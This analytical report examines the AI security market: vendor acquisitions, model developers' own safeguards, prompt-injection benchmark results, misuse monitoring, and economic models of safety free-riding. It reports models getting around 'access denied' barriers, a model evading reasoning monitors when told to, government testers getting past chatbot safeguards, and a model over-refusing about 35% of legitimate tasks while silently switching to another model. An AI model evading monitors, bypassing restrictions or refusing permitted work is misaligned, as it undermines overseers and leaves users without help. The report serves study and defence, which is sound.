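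Having fewer independent vendors also gives deployers less choice, particularly those that want one product and not a whole platform. If the best agent monitor is sold only with a particular firewall, a deployer that uses a different firewall has to replace it or accept a worse monitor.

The last danger is that many companies will depend on one supplier. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of a serious guardrail failure. If each has a different supplier and the failures are independent, about ten deployers will suffer one in a typical year. If all 1,000 share a supplier and its failures hit every customer, most years will have no failures, but about once a century all 1,000 will fail together. The average is the same, but it is much harder to get help, or to pay for the damage, when everyone is affected at once. CrowdStrike has already had a fault that hit many customers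 at once, when a faulty software update in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

A large supplier may well fail less often, because it can afford more testing and staff. For a small deployer, that could easily outweigh the disadvantage of failing at the same time as everyone else. Simultaneous failures matter more for a whole industry, such as banking when banks all buy from the same few platforms.

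### CrowdStrike and Zscaler

On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, about twelve times the combined known prices of the startups in the table. Zscaler is a network security company, not an AI security startup. It controls which systems a user or program can connect to, and checks each connection separately. CrowdStrike watches what happens on the device or in the cloud application. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike wants to combine the two to govern both what an agent does and where it connects.

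The commercial reasoning resembles F5's on a larger scale. CrowdStrike plans to sell its own and Zscaler's products under a single contract, and about 8,000 of Zscaler's customers don't yet buy from CrowdStrike. The companies expect more than $10 billion in combined annual recurring revenue, according to *CrowdStrike to Acquire Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Deal* (Lennon, 2026). An independent startup selling agent monitoring to one of those 8,000 customers would face a rival that can add the same function to an existing contract.

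Zscaler's shareholders and regulators still have to approve the deal, which the companies expect to complete in the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 fiscal year. Otto reports no specific competition investigation. Competition authorities usually worry most about mergers between direct rivals, and Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, describes the two companies as complementary. An authority could still ask whether the merged company would make its products work badly with rivals' products, or price the bundle so low that no single-product company could compete. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, said that other software makers could still build tools for its platform, but CrowdStrike could change that policy later unless a regulator makes it a condition of approval.

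A deployer that uses CrowdStrike and Zscaler as two separate layers of protection would also end up with one supplier for both. The layers would remain technically separate at first, but if CrowdStrike later put them under one administrator account, an attacker who stole that account could switch off both.

### Which products will become features?

Jonathan Care, the KuppingerCole analyst, told Zorz that he expects several kinds of AI security product to become parts of larger ones, including model scanning, inventories of the components in an AI system, and most products that check AI systems for risky settings. He said that standalone prompt-injection detection was "on borrowed time", because gateways and model developers' own guardrails would absorb it. The product he expects to survive decides what an agent may do while it is running, based partly on whom the agent is acting for. In the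 kettle case, it would decide whether the agent may refund £900 to this customer. A prompt-injection detector would only check whether the courier's email looked suspicious.

Some of the deals fit this forecast. Care points to Cisco buying Astrix, 1Password buying Apono and Check Point buying Cyata, which all brought identity controls for agents and other software into larger platforms. Cyata seems to have been cheap. SecurityWeek cites a report that Check Point paid about $150 million for Cyata, Cyclops and Rotate, including $85 million for Cyclops, which leaves about $65 million for the other two. Zenity, which makes decisions about agents as they run, sold for almost four times as much as either CalypsoAI or Lakera, which mainly sold filters and tests. But the companies differed in size, and the Zenity deal came more than a year later, so the prices are weak evidence about which products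 will last.

New companies keep entering the market, but most of them don't contradict Care's pessimism about independent products. Rein Security monitors running agents, so it is close to the category he expects to survive. AIR Security's checks on tools and add-ons are a better counterexample, since a gateway could easily include them. Lasso Security's attack classifier is another, although Lasso doesn't depend on it alone. If investors are backing these startups because they hope to sell them to a platform, new funding suggests more consolidation.

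Care's forecast is about products, which can survive even if their makers don't stay independent. Zenity sold the kind of protection he was most optimistic about, and it agreed to a takeover less than six weeks after the interview appeared. Renewals would be better evidence than funding rounds, because if customers keep paying independent vendors after their security platform offers a similar function for little or nothing, the independent products probably do something the platform's version can't.

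## Do model developers' own safeguards make outside vendors unnecessary?

Model developers include a lot of protection in the price of their models, and for some deployers it is enough. A shop whose chatbot only answers product questions may need only a well-trained model and a cheap filter. If the chatbot can pay refunds, the shop also needs a refund limit, which the developer can't set. Whether an outside vendor is worth paying for therefore depends mostly on which risk the deployer is worried about.

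### What developers do themselves

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave well, running it in closed-off environments, blocking harmful requests, and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers generally were combining safeguards this way so that one failure would do less harm.

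Training is the only one of these layers that changes the model itself. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, invents prompt injections, and OpenAI trains its models to resist them while still completing the user's task. Every deployer of those models benefits, with no extra software or delay.

Classifiers then check what users send and what the model replies. Anthropic sells one model under two names, with different levels of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that want Mythos for medical research or cyber defence must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI similarly invites security teams to apply for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it trained to find exploitable flaws in software.

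These safeguards can hinder honest users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the answer. A deployer could therefore pay for one model and unknowingly receive another's work.

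Developers also monitor accounts and can ban them. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). An outside vendor can block a message that reaches its filter, but it can't close the sender's account with the developer or see what the same person is doing elsewhere. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

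### How well current models resist prompt injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect prompt injection, in which attacks are hidden in material the model reads. In the first, which used GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second used 1,810 attacks from the IPI Arena, a benchmark run by Gray Swan, which makes red-teaming tools. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

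The 8.5% success rate for Gray Swan's attacks is over 15 attempts, while the 0.21% rate against GPT-Red is per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. The true average is probably higher, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

The failure rate fell by a factor of 18 on GPT-Red's attacks, but the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks over 15 attempts fell only by a factor of three. The two tests count results differently, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to how the model will handle attacks that OpenAI didn't invent.

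Other models in the same family can be much weaker. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol was almost as good as Astra at resisting users who tried to override its instructions. But Sol failed against 2.87% of indirect injection attacks, which is nearly 14 times Astra's rate if OpenAI ran the same test on both. A deployer that reads about the best model and buys another may get much less protection than it expects.

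A model's resistance to attack also depends on where it is used. In Anthropic's February 2026 results, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer Claude models do better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But a result in one setting is still weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

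TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these percentages are not the probability of a real breach. Most ordinary emails contain no attack, and a successful injection does little harm if the agent has no tool worth misusing. But a determined attacker can try more than 15 times.

Better models make an outside injection filter less valuable. Suppose a filter catches half of the attacks that get past the model. It would stop about 19 more attacks in every 1,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on GPT-Red's attacks, but only about one more at Astra's. The filter would cost the same and refuse as many harmless messages with either model. This supports Jonathan Care's view that standalone injection detectors have a poor future, at least for deployers that use the strongest models.

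### Watching for misuse without keeping customers' data

Some misuse is visible only over time. Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key to an AI model and uses it to write attack software in small pieces over two weeks. Each request may look like ordinary programming, so a classifier that checks them one at a time could miss the whole project. A system that keeps the requests and examines them together has a much better chance of spotting it.

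Many regulated companies had bought Claude with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that Anthropic analysed these customers' prompts and replies and then discarded them. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping this data for 30 days. Anthropic says the change took effect on 9 June 2026 and affected only organisations with zero data retention, because it already kept data from consumer accounts.

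Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule made it hard for them to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions.

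On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the activity records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The systems send any warning straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from the autumn, and offered eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

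Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Help Net Security points out that customers now have to investigate the warnings, so staff may be the larger cost. A big bank already has people for this, but a smaller company may turn on the monitoring and leave the warnings unread.

EFS should work well when someone steals a customer's key, because a customer such as a bank wants to know about the theft. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, since the warning goes to that same customer. Keeping each company's records in a separate account could also make it harder to notice one attacker using several companies' keys.

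EFS is a free alternative to part of the monitoring that AI security vendors sell. It has also exposed a problem for those vendors, because customers told Anthropic that they must notify their own customers and change contracts whenever another company holds their data. An outside vendor that copies prompts to its own servers creates the same work. Vendors that can run their software inside the customer's systems will find it easier to sell to banks and hospitals.

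### Who can prevent which risk?

Someone can prevent a harm only if they know enough to recognise it, are able to stop it, and have a reason to do so. The table shows who meets these conditions for six risks.

| Risk | Information | Means | Motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous knowledge | The developer tests what its model knows and sees patterns across accounts | The developer; a vendor only where a deployer has installed its filter | Mainly the developer, since the victims are often strangers to the deployer |
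| Prompt injection | The deployer knows what the user asked for; the developer and vendors know the attacks | All three | All three, especially the deployer whose money or data is at risk |
| Leaks of company data | The deployer knows what is secret and who may see it | The deployer and vendors; the developer can train the model to be careful | Mainly the deployer |
| Excessive agent permissions | The deployer; a vendor's discovery tool may find permissions it has forgotten | The deployer, often with an identity vendor's software | The deployer, although broad permissions also save it work |
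| Breach of a deployer's own policy | The deployer | The deployer, with a vendor's or cloud company's filter | The deployer |
| Misaligned model behaviour | The developer sees the training and the model's reasoning; the others see its actions | Only the developer can retrain the model; vendors and deployers can block actions | The developer and the deployer |

Outside vendors can do least to keep people from getting dangerous knowledge. A filter can spare a shop embarrassment by stopping its chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, but the person asking can go to another service. A developer's own chatbot has no separate deployer to buy a filter. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that its testers got past the safeguards of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and obtained information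 that could help someone carry out an attack. According to the report, officials from the four companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

Model developers can contribute little to enforcing a deployer's own policies. A developer's training can't teach a model that a particular shop refunds delivery charges on broken kettles but not on unwanted ones. The shop can write the rule into the model's instructions, and the model will usually follow it. To enforce the rule outside the model, the shop has to write its own software or buy some from a cloud company or specialist vendor.

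Developers' and vendors' protections overlap most on prompt injection, leaks and unwanted actions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous tasks it had designed to induce mistakes. It also tried giving them a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when to stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
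| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Adding written instructions to the old model reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing it with the new one. Deployers can therefore get some of the protection of a newer model by writing clear instructions themselves. But the instructions didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, and even with the new model and the instructions together, more than 4% of these difficult tasks ended in an unauthorised transaction.

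In another OpenAI test, Astra tried to get around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stakes were low and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Still, deployers should enforce restrictions in software where they can, rather than rely on the model to respect them.

Protecting against misaligned behaviour requires both the developer's safeguards and outside controls. Only the developer can find the cause, retrain the model and routinely read its full reasoning. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI now monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, with a system similar to the one it uses on its own staff's agents. An outside vendor normally sees only the agent's actions, but that is enough for many purposes. A refund limit, for example, works equally well whether a fraudster tricked the agent or the agent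 went wrong by itself.

The developer's ability to read its model's written reasoning may also be getting less useful. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI didn't find that Astra does this in normal use, and its other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved overall. But if reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what a model will do, checks on the model's actions, which outside vendors can sell, will matter more.

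### Competitors, suppliers and customers

Model developers and cloud companies compete with AI security vendors by offering cheap filters and free guard models. But vendors can also build their own products on free models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, so these models lower both vendors' development costs and the prices they can charge.

Many vendors also depend on developers for the models inside their products. Suppose a vendor charges $16 per million tokens and screens a 500-token message, earning 0.8 cents. If it asks Claude Fable 5.2 to judge the message against a 1,000-token policy and write a 100-token verdict, it owes Anthropic 1.6 cents at list price and loses money on the check. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the judgement costs about 0.02 cents, so the vendor can profit, but the judge is weaker. Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices and could use a stronger model for the same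 job.

A developer can also decide which vendors get its best tools. A red-teaming company that wants to use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber to look for weaknesses needs the developer's approval. Developers have good safety reasons to vet these customers, but vetting also gives them some power over companies that test their products. OpenAI now owns a testing company itself, Promptfoo.

Developers also use outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results from Gray Swan's benchmarks. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, including to a version with the biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days later, and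 OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary customer could not have found the weakness behind the classifiers. Anyone who later got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model itself. This kind of test works only if the developer agrees to switch off its safeguards for the tester, which a deployer or a vendor without an agreement can't expect.

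Some model developers run joint programmes with companies that also sell AI protection. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's most capable models for defence. FIS, which makes payment software for banks, uses the programme to test the models against its own systems. A security vendor that joins such a programme can learn about new attacks early, but it may also become more reluctant to publish an embarrassing test of its partner's model.

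### When an outside vendor is worth paying for

The best argument for relying on the developer's safeguards is that they come with the model. A deployer doesn't need to negotiate another contract, send its data to another company or wait for another check. The developer can also fix a weakness in the model itself, while a filter can only try to catch its effects. A small company with one model and no powerful tools would probably do better to spend its money on configuring that model properly than on a $200,000 guardrail contract.

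The argument for relying on developers' own safeguards is weaker when a company uses several models. EFS covers Claude, so a bank that also uses ChatGPT and Gemini could end up with three monitoring systems and three sets of warnings. An outside vendor can apply one policy to all three models and keep it in place when the bank changes models.

Vendors can also reveal differences between models that developers don't advertise. Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly the same safety score. But 61% of Fable's responses were empty, compared with 1% of those from Opus, which usually explained its refusals. This difference matters to a deployer building a customer-service agent, because a blank reply is safe but doesn't help the customer. Reco designed the test, so its results warrant the same caution as those of other vendors.

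Another reason to pay an outsider is that developers evaluate their own safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable hadn't written some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had usage records that nobody else could check and may well have been right, but it was judging a complaint about its own product. Developers do publish unflattering findings, as OpenAI did about Astra's reasoning, but they choose what to test and how to present the results.

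An outside vendor has no reason to hide a model's faults, but it tests its own guardrail, just as the developer tests its own model. A deployer that wants an independent assessment still has to run its own tests or use a tester that sells neither product.

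## Does outside protection lead model developers to do less?

In theory, outside protection can lead model developers to do less. A developer earns money from safety mainly because deployers value it, so it has less reason to prevent a problem that its customers will fix themselves. Two economic models show how this could happen, but they differ on whether the final product would be less safe. There is little evidence from practice. OpenAI has kept improving its models' resistance to attacks that vendors also try to stop, and Anthropic has given its coding agent more freedom because a guardrail now monitors it.

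### Substitutes and complements

Two kinds of safety effort are substitutes if doing more of one reduces the gain from doing more of the other. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the kettle shop's agent in a year, 4% of them get past the model, and each of those costs the shop £900. If the developer halves that rate, the shop saves £18,000. If the shop already has a filter that stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the same improvement saves only £9,000, so the shop will pay the developer less for it.

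The two efforts are complements if doing more of one increases the gain from the other. Suppose the shop won't let an agent pay refunds until a vendor's software can enforce a refund limit. Once it has that software, it uses the agent for thousands of refunds, so a model that makes fewer mistakes becomes worth more to it.

Neither of the two economic models includes guardrail vendors. Each has a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and one or more deployers that adapt it, and both sides can pay to make the product safer. Treating a guardrail purchase as the deployer's safety investment is therefore an interpretation, though it seems reasonable because the deployer chooses and pays for the guardrail. But both economic models assume that deployers know how much safety their money buys, and guardrail buyers often don't know this.

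### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer and a deployer that share the revenue from one product. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the deployer then raises it to β₁. Their payoffs are:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

In this model, r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how much safety costs each side. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

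A regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue, the developer invests, and finally the deployer invests. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and each company gets half the revenue. Without rules, each invests 0.25, because investing more would add more to its costs than to its half of the revenue. Final safety is 0.50.

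Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The rule reduces safety to 0.49. The developer knows the deployer must reach that level even if the model arrives with no safety work, so it invests nothing in safety. The deployer does all the safety work and stays in business only because it still earns slightly more than zero.

| | No rules | Floor of 0.49 on the deployer | Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer |
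| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's investment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Deployer's investment | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Deployer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but the formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 would also reduce safety. A floor just above 0.375 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the deployer reduces safety whenever both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the developer's share is small.

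The developer's response also depends on whether the companies can renegotiate. In the paper's version of the example, they respond to the rule by choosing new revenue shares that maximise their combined payoff. The developer then takes 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before, though safety still falls to 0.49. The developer gains mostly by taking the deployer's revenue.

Cheaper protection doesn't lead the developer to do less here unless a rule constrains the deployer's choice. If the deployer's cost, c₁, halves and the shares stay equal, the deployer adds 0.5 instead of 0.25, the developer still invests 0.25, and safety rises to 0.75. Each unit of safety brings in the same revenue however safe the product already is, so neither company's effort changes the value of the other's.

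In the guardrail market, a deployer's customer can impose requirements as a regulator would. For example, a bank can require its payroll supplier to monitor the supplier's AI agents. But a developer sells the same model to thousands of deployers, so it could safely cut back on its own protections only if many of them faced such requirements.

### Why rules for both companies can help both

In the example, the two companies together would earn the most if each invested 0.5, twice what each chooses. Each invests less because it pays the full cost of its own effort but gets only half of the extra revenue.

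A promise from the deployer wouldn't solve this. If the developer invested 0.5 first, the deployer would earn the most by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. The deployer would then earn 0.3125 and the developer 0.125, less than the developer earns without a deal. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest 0.5.

Safety floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product make the promise binding. Safety doubles, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. With equal shares, a floor of 1 on the deployer alone would produce an equally safe product, but the developer would invest only 0.29 and the deployer would earn nothing. The deployer therefore has a strong reason to want a floor for the developer too. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this need to make promises binding may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

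But the regulator needs to know where to set the floors and be able to check that they are met. Guardrails get so little independent testing that a deployer could easily appear to meet its floor without doing so.

### What happens when protection gets cheaper

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing deployers. The developer invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer then decides how much safety to add before competing for customers. In the model, safety investment means collecting extra training data, and each addition reduces accidents by less than the one before.

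The deployer follows a simple rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The deployer's own investment is k*, and the developer's is n. Even if the developer spends nothing on extra safety, n is 1, because the model has some safety to start with. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general safety work carries over to the deployer's task, so n^ρ is the safety that work contributes to the task. The deployer's target for total safety is k_m. The deployer invests the difference between k_m and n^ρ, or nothing if n^ρ already meets the target.

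The target equals (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). Here λ is the price of a unit of the deployer's protection, b is the size of the accident costs that protection can reduce, β is how quickly those costs fall as protection grows, and A is how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs. A deployer therefore sets a higher target when accidents are more expensive or protection is cheaper.

For example, let ρ be ½, β be 1, bA be 9, and λ_p, the developer's price for a unit of safety, be 1. The example also needs a value for mφMq*/B, which converts the deployers' savings into income for the developer. This factor depends on the number of deployers (m), the developer's bargaining power (φ), the size of the market (M), each deployer's output per customer (q*) and the type of fee (B). With subscription fees, it simplifies to mφ, which is 4 if there are eight deployers and each splits the gains equally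 with the developer.

| Price of the deployer's protection (λ) | Developer's contribution (n^ρ) | Each deployer's addition (k*) | Total safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the developer's contribution halves from 2 to 1. Its paid investment, n − 1, falls from 3 to 0, because the model's initial safety already contributes 1. But each deployer adds 3.24 instead of 1, so total safety rises from 3 to 4.24. The portion of accident costs that protection can reduce falls by 29%.

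The developer cuts back because its work was no longer making the products safer, only saving the deployers money. At a price of 1, the deployers would buy enough protection to reach a total of 3 units whatever the developer did, so each unit it contributed was one they didn't have to buy. When the price halves, each of those units saves them half as much, so they pay the developer less for it.

This is free-riding, in which one party benefits from another's effort and does less itself. The deployers also free-ride at a price of 2, when they buy no protection and rely entirely on the developer.

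In the example, halving λ also raises the developer's profit by about 4. The developer saves the 3 it was spending on safety, and its fees rise because the deployers' costs have fallen. A developer could therefore sincerely welcome cheap guardrails while spending less on safety itself.

The developer may already have been spending too little. With eight deployers, one more unit of contribution from the developer would save them 8λ in total but bring the developer only 4λ. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for a larger contribution, but each negotiates separately.

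### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a weak rule for deployers doesn't backfire. If deployers already want a total of 3, a required minimum of 2.9 changes nothing, because they would reach 3 even if the developer withdrew. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer that receives an AI model with no safety work would stop at 0.25 without a rule. A rule that forces the deployer to go further therefore protects the developer from the consequences of doing nothing.

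The timing of negotiations also matters. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fees after investing, so deployers pay it less if it leaves them more work. In the fixed-share example, the developer gets half the revenue even if it does none of the work. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to the earlier model's simplified costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining.

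Tsoy's version seems closer to how a deployer would handle prompt injection, because a shop that loses £900 to each successful attack has its own reasons to buy protection. Laufer and colleagues' version fits better when a deployer buys a guardrail mainly to satisfy an auditor or a customer.

Cheap protection could still reduce safety in Tsoy's model if guardrails work less well than deployers believe. Suppose the deployers buy what they think is 3.24 units, and the developer stops investing in response. If the guardrails actually provide less than 2 units, total safety falls below the original 3. This is probably the most plausible way for outside guardrails to make products less safe, because buyers find it so hard to measure miss rates.

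Tsoy's results cover accidents such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, which become steadily rarer with more safety training. The results exclude catastrophic risks, so the rising totals in the table are not evidence of whether someone could use a model to help build a biological weapon.

An extension of the model covers several risks and treats the costs of reducing each one as separate. Cheaper protection against prompt injection would then reduce only the developer's work on prompt injection. In a real company, the same researchers and training methods may help reduce several risks. Cutting a team that works on prompt injection could also weaken the AI model's refusals to help with weapons, or free money for improving them.

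### What developers say and do

OpenAI's public plans don't suggest that it is leaving prompt injection to vendors. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and its plans to invest heavily in defences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated attacks that find weaknesses in its browser agent so the company can fix them. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI said it would strengthen its models' safeguards and work with outside security experts.

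Later test results fit these plans. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded about a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made this improvement while vendors were raising money and selling protection against the same attacks, though it might have done more if those vendors hadn't existed. As companies give agents more valuable work, developers and deployers both have more reason to invest in safety, so both groups' investment could grow even if each partly replaces the other.

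OpenAI also tells deployers to do a lot themselves. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome" and advises companies to set limits that still hold when the agent makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. For example, a coding agent might be able to propose a change but not put it into production.

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder objected that this shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can train people to spot scams but only OpenAI can fix its models. The criticism is fair to the extent that a deployer can't retrain the model. But if no model will ever resist every attack, even a developer doing all it can would be right to recommend limits outside the model.

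Some deployers may be relying on developers instead. A survey in VentureBeat's *Agentic security* found that companies get their agent security largely from model and cloud providers. About two-thirds enforced limited permissions while agents ran, but fewer than one in five isolated their high-risk agents. This looks like the top row of the table, where deployers leave the work to the developer, though these companies may also just be short of time or staff.

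Competition with outside vendors could push developers to do more, because a developer that wants customers to choose its protection over a vendor's has a reason to improve it. Neither economic model covers this effect. Anthropic makes its own guardrail for Claude Code, its coding agent, and in August 2026 it stopped charging most subscribers for the extra text the guardrail processes. It also offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its monitoring for large companies, for free.

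To measure free-riding directly, researchers would need to know how much a developer spends on a particular risk before and after outside protection against it becomes cheaper. They would also need spending figures for a similar risk that vendors don't cover, to show what would have happened otherwise. Published test scores are a poor substitute for spending figures because better research or greater general ability can make a model harder to fool even if its developer spends less on safety.

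### Do protected deployers take more risks?

Protection can also change how deployers behave. People sometimes take more risks when they feel safer, an effect called risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving that cancelled out part of their benefit. Seat belts still make drivers safer if the loss is only partial, and researchers still debate how large such effects are.

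A related problem is moral hazard, where people take more risks because someone else bears the consequences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that software which automatically reverses an agent's mistakes can create this problem. The agent's developers benefit from letting it guess and act quickly, while others pay for the repeated repairs. The paper suggests counting every reversal against the agent's record, much as airlines record near misses.

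A deployer with a good guardrail might choose a weaker, cheaper model. The retailer with ten million requests a month would pay $140,000 for Claude Fable 5.2, but $61,750 for Claude Haiku 5.5 with Noma's hybrid runtime protection. There seems to be little public evidence on how many deployers choose a weaker model for this reason. Purchase records alone wouldn't settle the question, since a company may choose a small model because its tasks are easy.

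The best evidence that a guardrail can lead a developer to give its agent more freedom comes from Claude Code, which used to ask the user to approve many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that, for most subscribers, a classifier now reviews the actions instead, so that the agent can work for longer without interruption. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, uses auto mode to run research agents overnight.

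The guardrail, a classifier, also seems to be much better than the people it replaces at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

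The share of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86.4% under human review to 11%. As a rough estimate, an agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many such commands to cancel out that benefit. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far short of that. But the number of code changes is a crude measure of risk, and a mistake may do more damage if nobody is watching for the next six hours.

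Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode included serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. For those users, auto mode adds protection and takes away some freedom. In an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Growing trust can therefore lead users to loosen controls even without a new guardrail.

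This evidence is limited because Anthropic built, tested and sells the product. Users may also respond differently to a guardrail from an outside vendor. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Surveys of companies provide weaker evidence. Channel Insider's *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* reports that companies are waiting for better controls before they give agents more authority. If so, selling them guardrails will lead them to give agents that authority, which may be a reasonable trade. Caylent is a cloud consultancy that could profit from helping companies set up such controls.

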